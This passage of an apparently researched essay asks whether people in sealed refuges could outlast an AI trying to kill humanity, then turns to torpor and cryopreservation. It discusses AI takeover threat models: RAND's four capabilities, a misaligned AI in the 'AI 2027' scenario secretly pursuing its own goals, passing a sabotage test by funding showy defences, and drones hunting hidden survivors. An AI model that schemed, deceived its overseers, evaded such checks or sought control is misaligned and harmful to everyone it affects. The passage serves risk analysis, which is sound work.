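| Very airtight modern house | 5–14 cubic metres |
| Enough for four people to breathe, by Horn's allowance | 0.1 cubic metres |

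The fans in North American heating systems move between 23 and 57 cubic metres of air a minute, and thick filters would slow them, so an older house might not reach the required pressure even after weeks of work. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, the blogger chillphysicsenjoyer describes failing to seal the windows of a British flat. Tape would not stick to the brick, and rigid foam covered the opening but still had to be sealed to the wall.

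Horn estimates that the materials for a six-person shelter would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person, without labour. This includes food, a power system and protective suits. Horn hopes the government would protect utility workers and keep the grid running, but the shelter would have solar panels, batteries and a propane generator as a backup. Water would come from an old aquifer that surface water takes a century or more to reach.

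The filters could run for longer than a year if the occupants had spares, but food and human endurance would limit the stay more than the filters. Snyder-Beattie cites David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency whose carers kept him alive for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic bubble, though he had a working society outside to supply him. Snyder-Beattie does not think staying inside is a viable long-term strategy, and Horn sees the shelters as a way to keep more people alive while others work out how to make the outdoors safe again.

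The shelter could be very useful in an AI-assisted disaster, but it would offer almost no protection from an AI system searching for survivors. It sits in an ordinary building and depends on fans that run all day, so a cut in the plastic or a power failure would let in outside air.

### Gases that outlast a refuge

The RAND team came closest to refuting its hypothesis with climate change. Vermeer thinks warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

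The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage that The Sociable quotes. It adds that AI's role is unclear, since people could in principle do the same without AI. Anyone attempting it would have to hide industrial-scale production from international monitoring.

This is the worst of the three cases for people in a refuge. If a gas decays with an average lifetime of *L* years, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). With a lifetime of 1,000 years, 97% would remain when Jebari's refuge ran out of power after thirty years, and 90% after the century that Turchin and Green hoped their largest submarine would provide. The gas would keep heating the planet even if the AI had stopped running.

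Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for the three dangers the team studied, but industrial expansion could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity.

To kill everyone, an AI would need extinction as an objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing long enough to finish. It would also have to keep working without people long enough to kill the last communities.

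Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and researchers have observed systems that scheme and deceive.

The last capability matters most to people in hiding. An AI with only the other three could kill billions, but it would then start to fail. As long as an AI needs human maintainers, it also cannot cause complete extinction, because the maintainers are human.

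### What an AI still needs from people

According to the report, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a pandemic killed enough people. How quickly it shut down would depend on the equipment, and the table gives rough estimates based on ordinary service lives.

| Equipment | What people do for it | Time it might run untended |
|---|---|---|
| Most power stations and the grid | Deliver fuel, balance supply, repair lines | Days to weeks |
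| Backup generators at a data centre | Deliver diesel | One to a few days |
| Cooling systems | Replace pumps, filters and coolant | Months to a few years |
| Solar panels with batteries | Clean panels, replace batteries and inverters | About 10–15 years, with declining output |
| AI processors | Swap failed parts, make new ones | Years to decades |

Electricity would therefore be the first problem. Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that between 12 and 45 million workers, roughly 4 to 13% of the US population, would have to keep working to prevent infrastructure collapse in the United States. That many are needed to keep water, hospitals and power going for everyone else. An AI could let the hospitals close, so it would need far fewer workers.

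The AI might need very few if it prepared in advance. A data centre drawing one megawatt could run several hundred of today's AI processors. In a sunny place it would need about five megawatts of solar panels, covering perhaps ten hectares, and enough batteries to last the night. Like a refuge for humans, the site would have to last for years without supplies.

Processors are much harder to replace than to keep running. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI that lost this industry could not rebuild it with a few robots.

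But the AI might not need new chips for a long time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and nearly half involved the processors or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a processor, which overstates the losses, about 8% would fail each year. At that rate, an AI that started with 100,000 processors would still have about 43,000 after ten years and 8,000 after thirty. These figures could be too high, because old chips may fail faster than new ones. But a shortage of chips would probably not save people whose food ran out after a year or two.

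The AI would need hands most for repairs. Someone has to replace leaking pumps, clear blocked filters and find broken cables, often in cramped spaces that weren't designed for robots. Factories had more than four million industrial robots by the end of 2024, but most repeat one task in a place that people have prepared for them. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have built other robots for weeks without workers on the floor, although people still deliver the parts and fix what breaks. In 2025 humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded metal sheets at a BMW plant in South Carolina, which is much simpler than keeping a power grid running.

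*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) notes that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. In late 2026, people still do the physical work of running grids and chip factories, so an AI that killed most people now would probably lose the public grid within weeks, although a well-prepared site with its own power might keep running for years. Survivors in a well-stocked refuge would have a fair chance of outlasting the AI, but people in a bioshelter with one year's food might not.

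### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that the RAND team had studied the wrong sequence of events. It argued that an AI could first take control with few deaths, as Germany did in the Netherlands in 1940, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The AI might order some people to kill others, or have people build weapons under a pretext. The Observatory also pointed out that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would keep to the three dangers RAND examined.

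Most of the obstacles Vermeer describes come from people. An AI has to hide its chemical production because inspectors would stop it, and it has to persuade people because they could refuse. After a takeover there would be no independent inspectors, refusing would be dangerous, and the AI would already control the physical systems it needed. The takeover would not immediately increase the number of warheads in the world or make remote places easier to reach.

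The AI would then need human workers only temporarily. It could keep people working in power stations and chip factories while they built the robots that would replace them. Going from 10,000 general-purpose robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, which is about 13 years if the number doubles every year and just over three if it doubles every three months. Both rates are guesses, but an AI with secure control could wait even at the slower rate. People who had entered a refuge at the time of the takeover would face an even stronger AI when their supplies ran out.

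The Observatory goes too far if it means that control would make killing everyone easy. People have successfully hidden from regimes that ruled their country and wanted them dead, usually with help from neighbours and until an outside army arrived. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army, but the AI would still have to find the people in hiding. How long that took would depend on its drones and sensors.

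An AI that took control would not necessarily kill everyone, either. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial failure to the death of everyone needs its own evidence. In the Observatory's sequence, an AI must win control and later kill everyone, whether on purpose or as a side effect. Greenblatt estimates that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, so the second step is far from certain. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself, an outcome the RAND study excluded by counting only extinction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by other RAND researchers, warns that governments have no common framework for detecting or handling a loss of control.

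RAND's result therefore holds for an AI that attacks before it has control, or before it can do without human workers. RAND is right that neither nuclear war nor a single pathogen would reach everyone, and that an AI would have to keep working to kill the survivors. But this does not put an upper limit on the total risk of extinction, because an AI capable of long-term planning would have a strong reason to wait.

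An AI might still attack too early if it misjudged its own needs, or if people were about to shut it down or replace it with a rival. A group of people might also direct it to attack without caring whether it kept running afterwards. A refuge has the best chance in these cases, provided the attack does not leave the planet too hot to live on.

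## The search for the last survivors in AI 2027

The RAND team concluded that an AI would have to keep working long enough to kill the last isolated communities, but did not describe how it would find them. The best-known scenario in which an AI does find them is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it. The scenario has two endings. People keep control in the "slowdown" ending, but in the "race" ending, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought more likely, most people die within hours. The scenario gives half a sentence to the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, who are "mopped up by drones".

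### What the AI controls by 2030

In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Its AI, Agent-4, has secretly acquired its own goals and designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve them. Neither tries to escape. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that an escaped AI would have few processors and might be caught, while one that stayed could end up directing the company and then the government.

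In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Both countries also build weapons, including insect-sized drones. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, but both AIs are misaligned, and so is the successor. By early 2030 its factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it has captured governments and the media. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way and releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed before they kill.

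Lifland said the AI waits so long to make very sure that it can survive without people, though the team had not thought much about the exact timing. By the time it attacks, it therefore has the last capability on the RAND team's list, and people in a bunker could not expect it to break down. They would also get no warning, because life is prosperous and most diseases have cures until the attack. Anyone who ran for a shelter when the deaths began would probably have been infected by then, so the survivors would mostly be people who were already sealed in or at sea.

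### The missing steps

Hundreds of thousands of people might survive even a very deadly pandemic. To kill them all, the AI would have to work out who was missing, decide where to look, find each hiding place, break in, and confirm that nobody was left. AI 2027 doesn't describe any of these steps or say how long they would take. Its sentence about survivors also doesn't mention islanders, uncontacted peoples or the crews of Antarctic stations.

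AI 2027 compares guessing at the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it includes specific details to make the story concrete. The half-sentence is therefore best read as an illustration, not as evidence that drones could find every shelter. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

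Some of the missing steps would be easier in the scenario than today. Robots scan the brains of the dead, which would also give the AI a list of the people it had killed. It could compare that list with population registers to find out who was missing from it. Since the AI had spent two years advising governments and running much of the economy, it could also look up what those people had bought and where they were last seen.

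### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

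The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Its main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. The update calculates that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

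Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the revision goes in the right direction, but he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

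All these dates are for the automation of research. A hunt for survivors would also need factories, robots and sensors, which take longer. If the scenario's gap of two to three years between automated research and the hunt is about right, the hunt would still begin around 2030. A refuge that took five years to build would not be ready by then, even if work began today.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin wrote that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps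 and filters in people's buildings.

He gave rough figures for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these come to

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases, passes from one person to roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut in transmission would bring that number down to about one or below, so outbreaks would die out. Machines that continuously sequence genetic material in the air could also detect an unfamiliar germ before anyone fell ill. Buterin did not expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he thought a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

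The defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every defence at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody prepares. Buterin was hopeful about the second condition because software developers could use equally capable AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. For the third, he wanted people to have loyal AI on their own devices that could warn them about manipulation.

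Most of this concerns how many people survive the first attack. It bears on refuges indirectly, since an AI fighting armed opponents would have fewer drones to search mines, and people in hiding might find others alive when they came out.

### Kokotajlo's answers

Kokotajlo (2025) replied in comments on a repost of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. His central objection is that nobody in the race ending ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved the problem. The leading companies buy, absorb or crush their rivals, so by 2029 nearly all new technology comes from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. These AIs would have no reason to build effective defences.

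He agreed that a well-prepared rival with a trustworthy AI could defeat any particular method of attack, including biological weapons. But he feared that a rival six months behind would still lose, because the stronger AI would find another method. For example, protecting France's power grid from hackers would not be enough if France then had to fight the robot armies of the United States and China.

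Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful because robots and factories take years to build, so a six-month delay might not be decisive. He also suggested a test for sabotage, in which OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo thought the AI could pass this test by funding plenty of conspicuous defensive projects and neglecting the few that would stop it. He thought some employees would become suspicious, but too few to get it shut down.

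Kokotajlo has the better argument within the scenario, because the race ending is written so that it meets none of Buterin's three conditions. Buterin's reply applies to a different future, in which several groups have comparable AI and at least one of them can trust its own AI. Lukas Finnveden warned that even then, several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer a deal with people and expose the others.

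Kokotajlo also suspected that real events would be messier than the scenario, which AI 2027 kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine a war instead of a single clean strike. More people would probably survive the first weeks of a war, and more of them would have time to reach shelter.

### Turchin's drone arithmetic

Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* calculates what it would take to kill everyone with drones alone. The cheapest drone with a camera cost about $30 in 2018, so one for each of ten billion people would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery, defences and failures. Killing each person in a bunker, warship or defended base would take hundreds of drones. Even if millions of people were in such places, this would take about a billion drones, a small fraction of the total.

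Range was a greater obstacle than price. A small battery-powered drone could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres. A fuel engine might extend the range to 1,000 kilometres. A drone that recharged from sunlight could keep going much longer, but at perhaps 10 kilometres a day it would need years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean. Turchin therefore thought that people on very remote islands might survive. He put the chance that drone swarms alone would cause extinction at about 1%, and only if advanced AI came late.

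The small attack drones that Ukraine mass-produces are a more realistic basis for the price than a $30 toy. They cost roughly $400 to $500 each and usually fly 10 to 20 kilometres. At $450, one for each of today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $3.7 trillion. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, and its officials said the country could make more than eight million in 2026. At eight million a year, making 8.2 billion drones would take about a thousand years.

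Forecasts of drone production have been both too high and too low. Turchin relied on a forecast of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021, but Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on the catastrophic risks of military AI, give a figure of only about five million for 2020. They also cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine's factories could now build that many in four days. Maas and colleagues concluded that limited output and high costs made a global massacre by drones unlikely in the near term. The limits on output have loosened a great deal since then, but an army of billions is still far off.

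Consensus-1 would not need billions of drones, because disease kills most people. Under Turchin's rule, taking 300 drones per person as an example, destroying a refuge of 150 people would require 45,000 drones. They would cost about $20 million at Ukrainian prices, and Ukraine could build them in about two days. Jebari's refuge might cost a hundred to a thousand times as much as the drones. Distance would also offer less protection, since the AI's factories already stand on the icecaps and across much of the ocean, far closer to the remote islands than Turchin assumed. The AI could destroy a refuge cheaply once it had located it, so its difficulty would be in finding one.

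### How long a search would take

The model used earlier for drones hunting a submarine comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on search problems for the US Navy during the Second World War, and one result was this random-search formula for the chance *P* of having found a target:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*WVt*/*A*)

The sweep width *W* is the width of the strip in which a searcher would detect the target, multiplied by the number of searchers. *V* is their speed, *t* is the time and *A* is the area to be searched.

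The exponential accounts for a random searcher often covering the same ground twice. Each short stretch of its path has a small, independent chance of crossing the target, so the chance of missing every time shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. When the swept area equals *A*, a random searcher has a 63% chance of having found the target, while one that never overlapped its own path would be certain to have found it.

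Suppose 100,000 drones each sweep a strip 1 km wide at 50 km/h. Together they cover five million square kilometres an hour, so in about 30 hours they sweep an area equal to all the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres. A buried shelter is much harder to spot than a house or a field, so suppose a drone passing over it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting it. That reduces the effective sweep width from a kilometre to a metre and raises the average time to find the shelter to 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years.

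Nobody has measured the chance of detection per pass, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of noticing the shelter on one pass | Average time to find it | Found within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 years | 25% | 77% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34 years | 3% | 14% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 340 years | 0.3% | 1.5% | 8% |

A bioshelter with a year's food would probably run out before the drones found it, even in the top row. Jebari's refuge, with supplies for thirty years, would need to be in the bottom row to have a good chance of staying hidden for that long. Small differences in a bunker's heat, exhaust air and other signatures could determine which row it belonged in.

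The AI would also have to find every shelter. If *m* shelters are equally hard to find and finding one gives no clue to the others, the average time to find the last is

*T* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)

where *T* is the average for a single shelter. With *T* at 3.4 years, finding all twenty of the shelters that 3,000 people would need takes about 12 years on average, and finding a thousand takes about 25. Numbers help, but slowly. They would help much less if the occupants of one shelter kept a list of the others.

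### What the formula leaves out

The assumption most favourable to the AI is that each drone pass has an independent chance of finding a shelter. This is plausible if the shelter is detectable only now and then, such as when someone opens a hatch or warm air escapes on a cold night. But if a drone misses a shelter because its sensors cannot detect anything through 100 metres of rock, repeated passes would also miss it, and the AI would need different sensors or espionage.

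The formula also leaves out false alarms. The drones would flag animal burrows, hot springs, abandoned mines and rotting buildings. If they reported one suspicious spot for every 1,000 square kilometres, the first sweep would produce about 149,000 reports. If each took ten hours to check, about 50,000 ground robots could finish before the next sweep ended. That is a lot of work for a damaged system, but the factories in AI 2027 make that many robots in a day and a half. The AI could also skip places it had already checked, unless someone had moved in since.

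Terrain and weather help the people in hiding. Forest, snow and overhanging rock block a camera's view, and storms would ground small aircraft, so part of the search area would get far fewer useful passes than average. A steep, wooded valley might be a much better site than the open plain where so many commercial bunkers stand.

Upkeep could change the result more than anything else on the searcher's side. Small electric drones need to recharge after an hour or less, so keeping 100,000 in the air would take several times that number, plus charging stations on every continent and machines to repair them. If the drones had to run on solar power and covered only Turchin's 10 kilometres a day, one sweep would take 149 days. The average time to find the shelter in the top row would then rise from 3.4 years to about 400 years. A failing system that lost its charging network might never find most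 hidden shelters.

Records would shorten the search by shrinking the area to be covered. If the AI could tell from maps and purchase orders that a shelter lay in a particular 1% of the world's land, the average search time would fall from 3.4 years to about 12 days, and if it had the address, it would not need to search. Viliam, a commenter in the discussion of Buterin's essay, expected an AI to keep a list of everyone who used filtered air and to target them separately on the day of the attack. Old shelters whose records nobody put on a computer are the most likely to escape such a list, provided their owners told no one and bought nothing traceable.

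Viliam also doubted that the AI would need to finish the search, because people who stayed underground for decades could not harm it and would reveal themselves if they tried to rebuild an industry. In the race ending, survivors would not have decades, because by 2035 Consensus-1 has remade the Earth's surface and launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space. If drones had a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a shelter on each pass, the shelter would have about an 86% chance of staying hidden for those five years, but its occupants would have no habitable land to return to.

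## Hibernation and cryopreservation

People hiding from an AI system that is searching for them still need food, air and power, and most shelters would run short of something within a few years. Torpor, a reversible state of low metabolism and usually low body temperature, could make supplies last longer. Cryopreservation, the storage of cells, organs or bodies at very low temperature in the hope of later revival, would remove the need for food and air. A more drastic option is to store only embryos or genetic data, from which someone could later raise new people.

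In general, the less a scheme needs during the wait, the more it demands of whoever ends it.

| Scheme | What it saves | What it still needs | Longest time shown | Who or what ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people in torpor | At best about three-quarters of food, air and body heat | Some food and air, power, nursing | About 14 days, in hospital patients | A timer, or a crew on watch |
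| Frozen bodies or brains | All food and air, most space | Constant cold, below about −120 °C | Decades in storage, but no revival | Someone with medicine that does not exist yet |
| Frozen embryos | Nearly everything | A little liquid nitrogen | About 30 years, followed by a healthy birth | Women to carry them and adults to raise the children |
| Genetic data | Nearly everything, even the cold | A durable disk or plate | No person ever made from data | People who can build a genome and a living cell around it |

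### How animals hibernate

When people get cold, they shiver and burn more energy to stay warm. Hibernating animals suppress this response. *Alpha-2-adrenergic agonists reduce resting energy expenditure in humans during external cooling* explains that these animals may begin by cutting their metabolism while they are still warm. Their temperature then falls, and the cooler tissue needs even less oxygen.

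The depth of torpor varies widely between species. The review *Sedative Agents, Synthetic Torpor, and Long-Haul Space Travel* (Cahill, Matveychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes arctic ground squirrels that cool to −2.9 °C, cut their metabolism by more than 99% and have heart rates of three or four beats a minute. Black bears cool only from 36 to 30 °C, yet their metabolism drops to about a quarter of its resting rate, and they can go seven months without eating, drinking or urinating. Bears are the more realistic model for humans because they are closer to us in weight and because mild cooling is less dangerous.

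A person with a hibernating bear's metabolism would burn about 400 kilocalories a day. A kilogram of body fat supplies roughly 7,700, so a year of sleep would use about 19 kg. Some people could spare that much, but nobody could carry enough for thirty years. Long-term sleepers would have to wake to eat, or someone would have to feed them through a tube.

### Inducing torpor in rodents and people

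The best animal evidence comes from an ultrasound experiment. In *Induction of a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state in rodents by ultrasound* (2023), Yang, Yuan and colleagues attached small probes to the heads of mice and aimed them at the preoptic area, a part of the brain that helps control body temperature. Six ten-second bursts activated neurons there. The mice stopped making heat in their brown fat and lost more heat through their tails. Their core temperature fell by about 3 °C, their oxygen use by 37% and their heart rate by nearly half, and they recovered without help in under an hour.

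The researchers then added a controller that switched the ultrasound on whenever a mouse warmed up, which kept four mice at about 33 °C for 24 hours. The method also worked in rats, which do not enter torpor naturally, but the senior researcher, Hong Chen, called the effect in rats mild in Scientific American's *Ultrasound Puts Animals into a Curious Hibernation-Like State*. Torpor may protect organs as well as save energy. *Synthetic torpor in the rat protects the heart from ischaemia-reperfusion injury* (Elley, Taddei and colleagues, 2026) reports that rats in synthetic torpor had less heart damage after blood flow was cut off and restored.

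Doctors already cool some patients to 32–34 °C, mainly to protect the brain after cardiac arrest. They sedate the patient, lower the temperature by one or two degrees an hour and rewarm more slowly. At 32 °C the body uses up to 30% less oxygen. Cahill and colleagues report that doctors have done this safely for up to 14 days, the longest that humans have spent in anything resembling torpor. Intensive care staff watch these patients around the clock.

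A group at the University of Pittsburgh has tested a milder method on healthy people, using the sedative dexmedetomidine, which suppresses the body's defence against cold but leaves people breathing on their own. Flickinger, Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Sustained metabolic reduction and hypothermia in humans*, gave it to 11 volunteers for six hours and put cooling pads on the backs of seven. The cooled volunteers' temperature fell from 36.9 to 35.4 °C, and their energy use fell by about 19%. The researchers could still wake them by speaking to them.

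The next trial tested whether the effect would last. Callaway, Weissman and colleagues (2026), in *Dexmedetomidine effects on metabolic rate over 5 days in humans*, gave five people the drug for 18 hours a day and left the other six hours for meals, washing and exercise. On the first day, six hours after the infusion began, the people given the drug used 30% less energy than people on a placebo. After the second day the effect had gone because their bodies had adapted to the drug, although its level in their blood had not changed. Participants reported anxiety and insomnia afterwards, and the team stopped enrolling people early.

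If torpor cuts food use by a fraction *r*, stored food lasts 1/(1 − *r*) times as long. The table assumes that people could stay in each state indefinitely, which nobody can yet do.

| State | Cut in metabolism | How long a year's food would last |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, sedated and cooled for six hours | 19% | 15 months |
| Patients at 32 °C, or volunteers on the first day of sedation | 30% | 17 months |
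| Hibernating bear | 75% | 4 years |
| Arctic ground squirrel | 99% | 100 years |

The metabolic slowdown that doctors and researchers have achieved in people would therefore add only a few months to a year's supplies, even if it could continue. Bear-like torpor would make the thousand tonnes of food in a thirty-year refuge for 150 people last more than a century. But thirty years is nearly 800 times as long as the 14-day record, and the longest known hibernation among wild mammals, that of edible dormice, lasts a little over eleven months. WashU's *Synthetic torpor has potential to redefine medicine* lists long-term risks and side effects among the things researchers still need to study.

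### Crews that take turns sleeping

Space agencies are interested in torpor because food and water are heavy. *Hibernating astronauts* (Choukèr, Bereiter-Hahn and colleagues, 2018) estimates that torpor could reduce a crew's intake of both by up to 75%. The European Space Agency has a research group on torpor, according to *Hibernation and Radioprotection*, and in 2019 the agency's engineers estimated that hibernation could cut the mass of a six-person Mars ship by about a third. Torpor may also reduce radiation damage. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats in artificial torpor had less injury to the liver and testicles after a dose of X-rays.

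The most useful design for refuges is one that the American company SpaceWorks produced with NASA funding. Crew members would sleep for about two weeks at a time and take turns staying awake for a few days, so somebody would always be on watch. If a refuge of 150 people kept two awake at a time in one-month shifts, each person would be awake for about five months in thirty years. The people on watch could fix pumps, listen to the radio and decide when to wake the others.

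That schedule would require each person to sleep for more than six years between shifts. Even if space agencies learned to keep people in hibernation for an entire flight to Mars, that would be only about seven months, roughly as long as a bear hibernates, and most of the problem would remain unsolved.

### Freezing without ice

Ordinary freezing destroys tissue because water forms ice crystals. The crystals push cells apart, and the salt left in the remaining liquid draws water out of the cells. Vitrification avoids this by replacing much of the water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that act as antifreeze, and cooling the tissue so fast that the liquid thickens into a glass before crystals can form. Below about −120 °C an organ can remain stable for a very long time, and "we think indefinitely," the surgeon Erik Finger says in an interview quoted in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen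 for a Year* (Phelan, 2026).

The chemicals that prevent ice are toxic, so there is a narrow range of concentrations that avoids ice without doing too much damage. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026), slices of mouse brain needed a concentration of at least 58% to avoid ice during cooling. Slices treated at 59% later used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue, and those treated at 65% used less than half as much as fresh tissue.

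Larger organs and bodies are harder to cryopreserve. The time heat takes to cross an object grows with the square of its thickness, so the middle of a torso 25 cm thick takes about 25 times as long to cool as the middle of a kidney 5 cm thick. Slower cooling gives ice more time to form, so preventing it requires stronger protective chemicals, which a large organ also takes longer to absorb. Ice can also form during rewarming, and uneven heating can crack the glassy tissue.

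### Kidneys, brains and whole bodies

Organ cryopreservation has advanced furthest with kidneys. In 2023 a University of Minnesota team led by Finger and the engineer John Bischof stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days, then transplanted them into rats, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. In 2025 a team from Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a pig kidney that had been cryopreserved for ten days, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF-funded researchers successfully transplant cryopreserved pig kidney*.

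In October 2026 the Minnesota team reported results with pig kidneys that weighed about 100 grams, close to the size of human kidneys. The Brighter Side of News' *Magnetic nanoparticles rewarm and restore function to pig kidneys* describes how the team filled the blood vessels with cryoprotectant and tiny particles of iron oxide, cooled the organs to −150 °C, and later heated the particles with an alternating magnetic field. This warmed each kidney from the inside in under six minutes.

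One kidney produced urine on a machine after 366 days in storage. Three others regained blood flow and made urine immediately after being transplanted, but the team observed them for only two hours. On the machine, the stored kidneys cleared waste from the blood less than a quarter as fast as fresh ones. The recipe that had worked for rat kidneys failed in these larger organs, so the team had to develop a new one. Preserving a whole body would require a method that suited every organ at once.

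*Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) shows that researchers can now vitrify up to three litres of cryoprotectant and evenly rewarm up to two. They also vitrified pig livers but did not rewarm them. By comparison, an adult human has a volume of about 70 litres.

The brain matters most because it holds a person's memories and character. German and colleagues stored slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for memory, for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals, and their connections could still strengthen with use, which is thought to be how the brain stores memories. The team then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and kept them at −140 °C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue. The researchers cut the brains into slices to test them, so no mouse was revived, and such slices survive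 for only 10 to 15 hours.

German told BBC Science Focus in *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* that the result was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, from September 2026, found that lab-grown clumps of human brain cells were as active after vitrification as before. It also found preliminary evidence that they can be stored for over a year.

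Nobody has revived a whole mammal from storage at these temperatures. The closest result dates from the 1950s, when Audrey Smith and James Lovelock revived hamsters that had been partly frozen at around −1 °C for about an hour. Much of the water in the hamsters' bodies was still liquid.

### Keeping the cold

A frozen person needs no food but must be kept cold constantly. Most long-term stores use liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C. Even the best vacuum flask lets in a little heat, which boils off the nitrogen, so it has to be refilled. Nowhere on the Earth's surface is cold enough to make the nitrogen unnecessary. The lowest air temperature ever measured, in Antarctica, was −89 °C.

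A flask holding four bodies and 1,500 litres of liquid nitrogen, and losing 12 litres a day, would run dry in about four months if not refilled. Replacing each day's loss with a small nitrogen plant would take roughly 18 kilowatt-hours, or about 190 watts of continuous power per body. That is around half of what a waking person's lights, pumps and air supply would use. Storing only heads would cut this to perhaps 20 watts each, since about 40 would fit in the same flask.

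The alternative is to have nitrogen delivered. A store of 150 bodies would need about 166,000 litres a year, or eight tanker loads. Deliveries would stop if the economy collapsed, and if they continued after an AI takeover, the tankers would reveal the site's location.

Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death, depends on continuous upkeep. James Bedford, frozen in California in 1967, is still in storage because people have kept paying for it and topping up the liquid nitrogen. In the 1970s, a Californian cryonics group ran out of money, and nine bodies thawed in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth.

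Even perfect cold would not preserve people forever, because frozen cells cannot repair the damage that natural radiation does to their DNA. A dose of about 4 sieverts kills roughly half of the people who receive it at once. At one or two thousandths of a sievert a year, a frozen body would take 2,000 to 4,000 years to build up that dose, far longer than a refuge's food supply would last. If an AI filled the air with greenhouse gases that lasted a thousand years, frozen storage might in principle outlast most of the warming, but somebody would have to make liquid nitrogen throughout.

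### Embryos and genetic data

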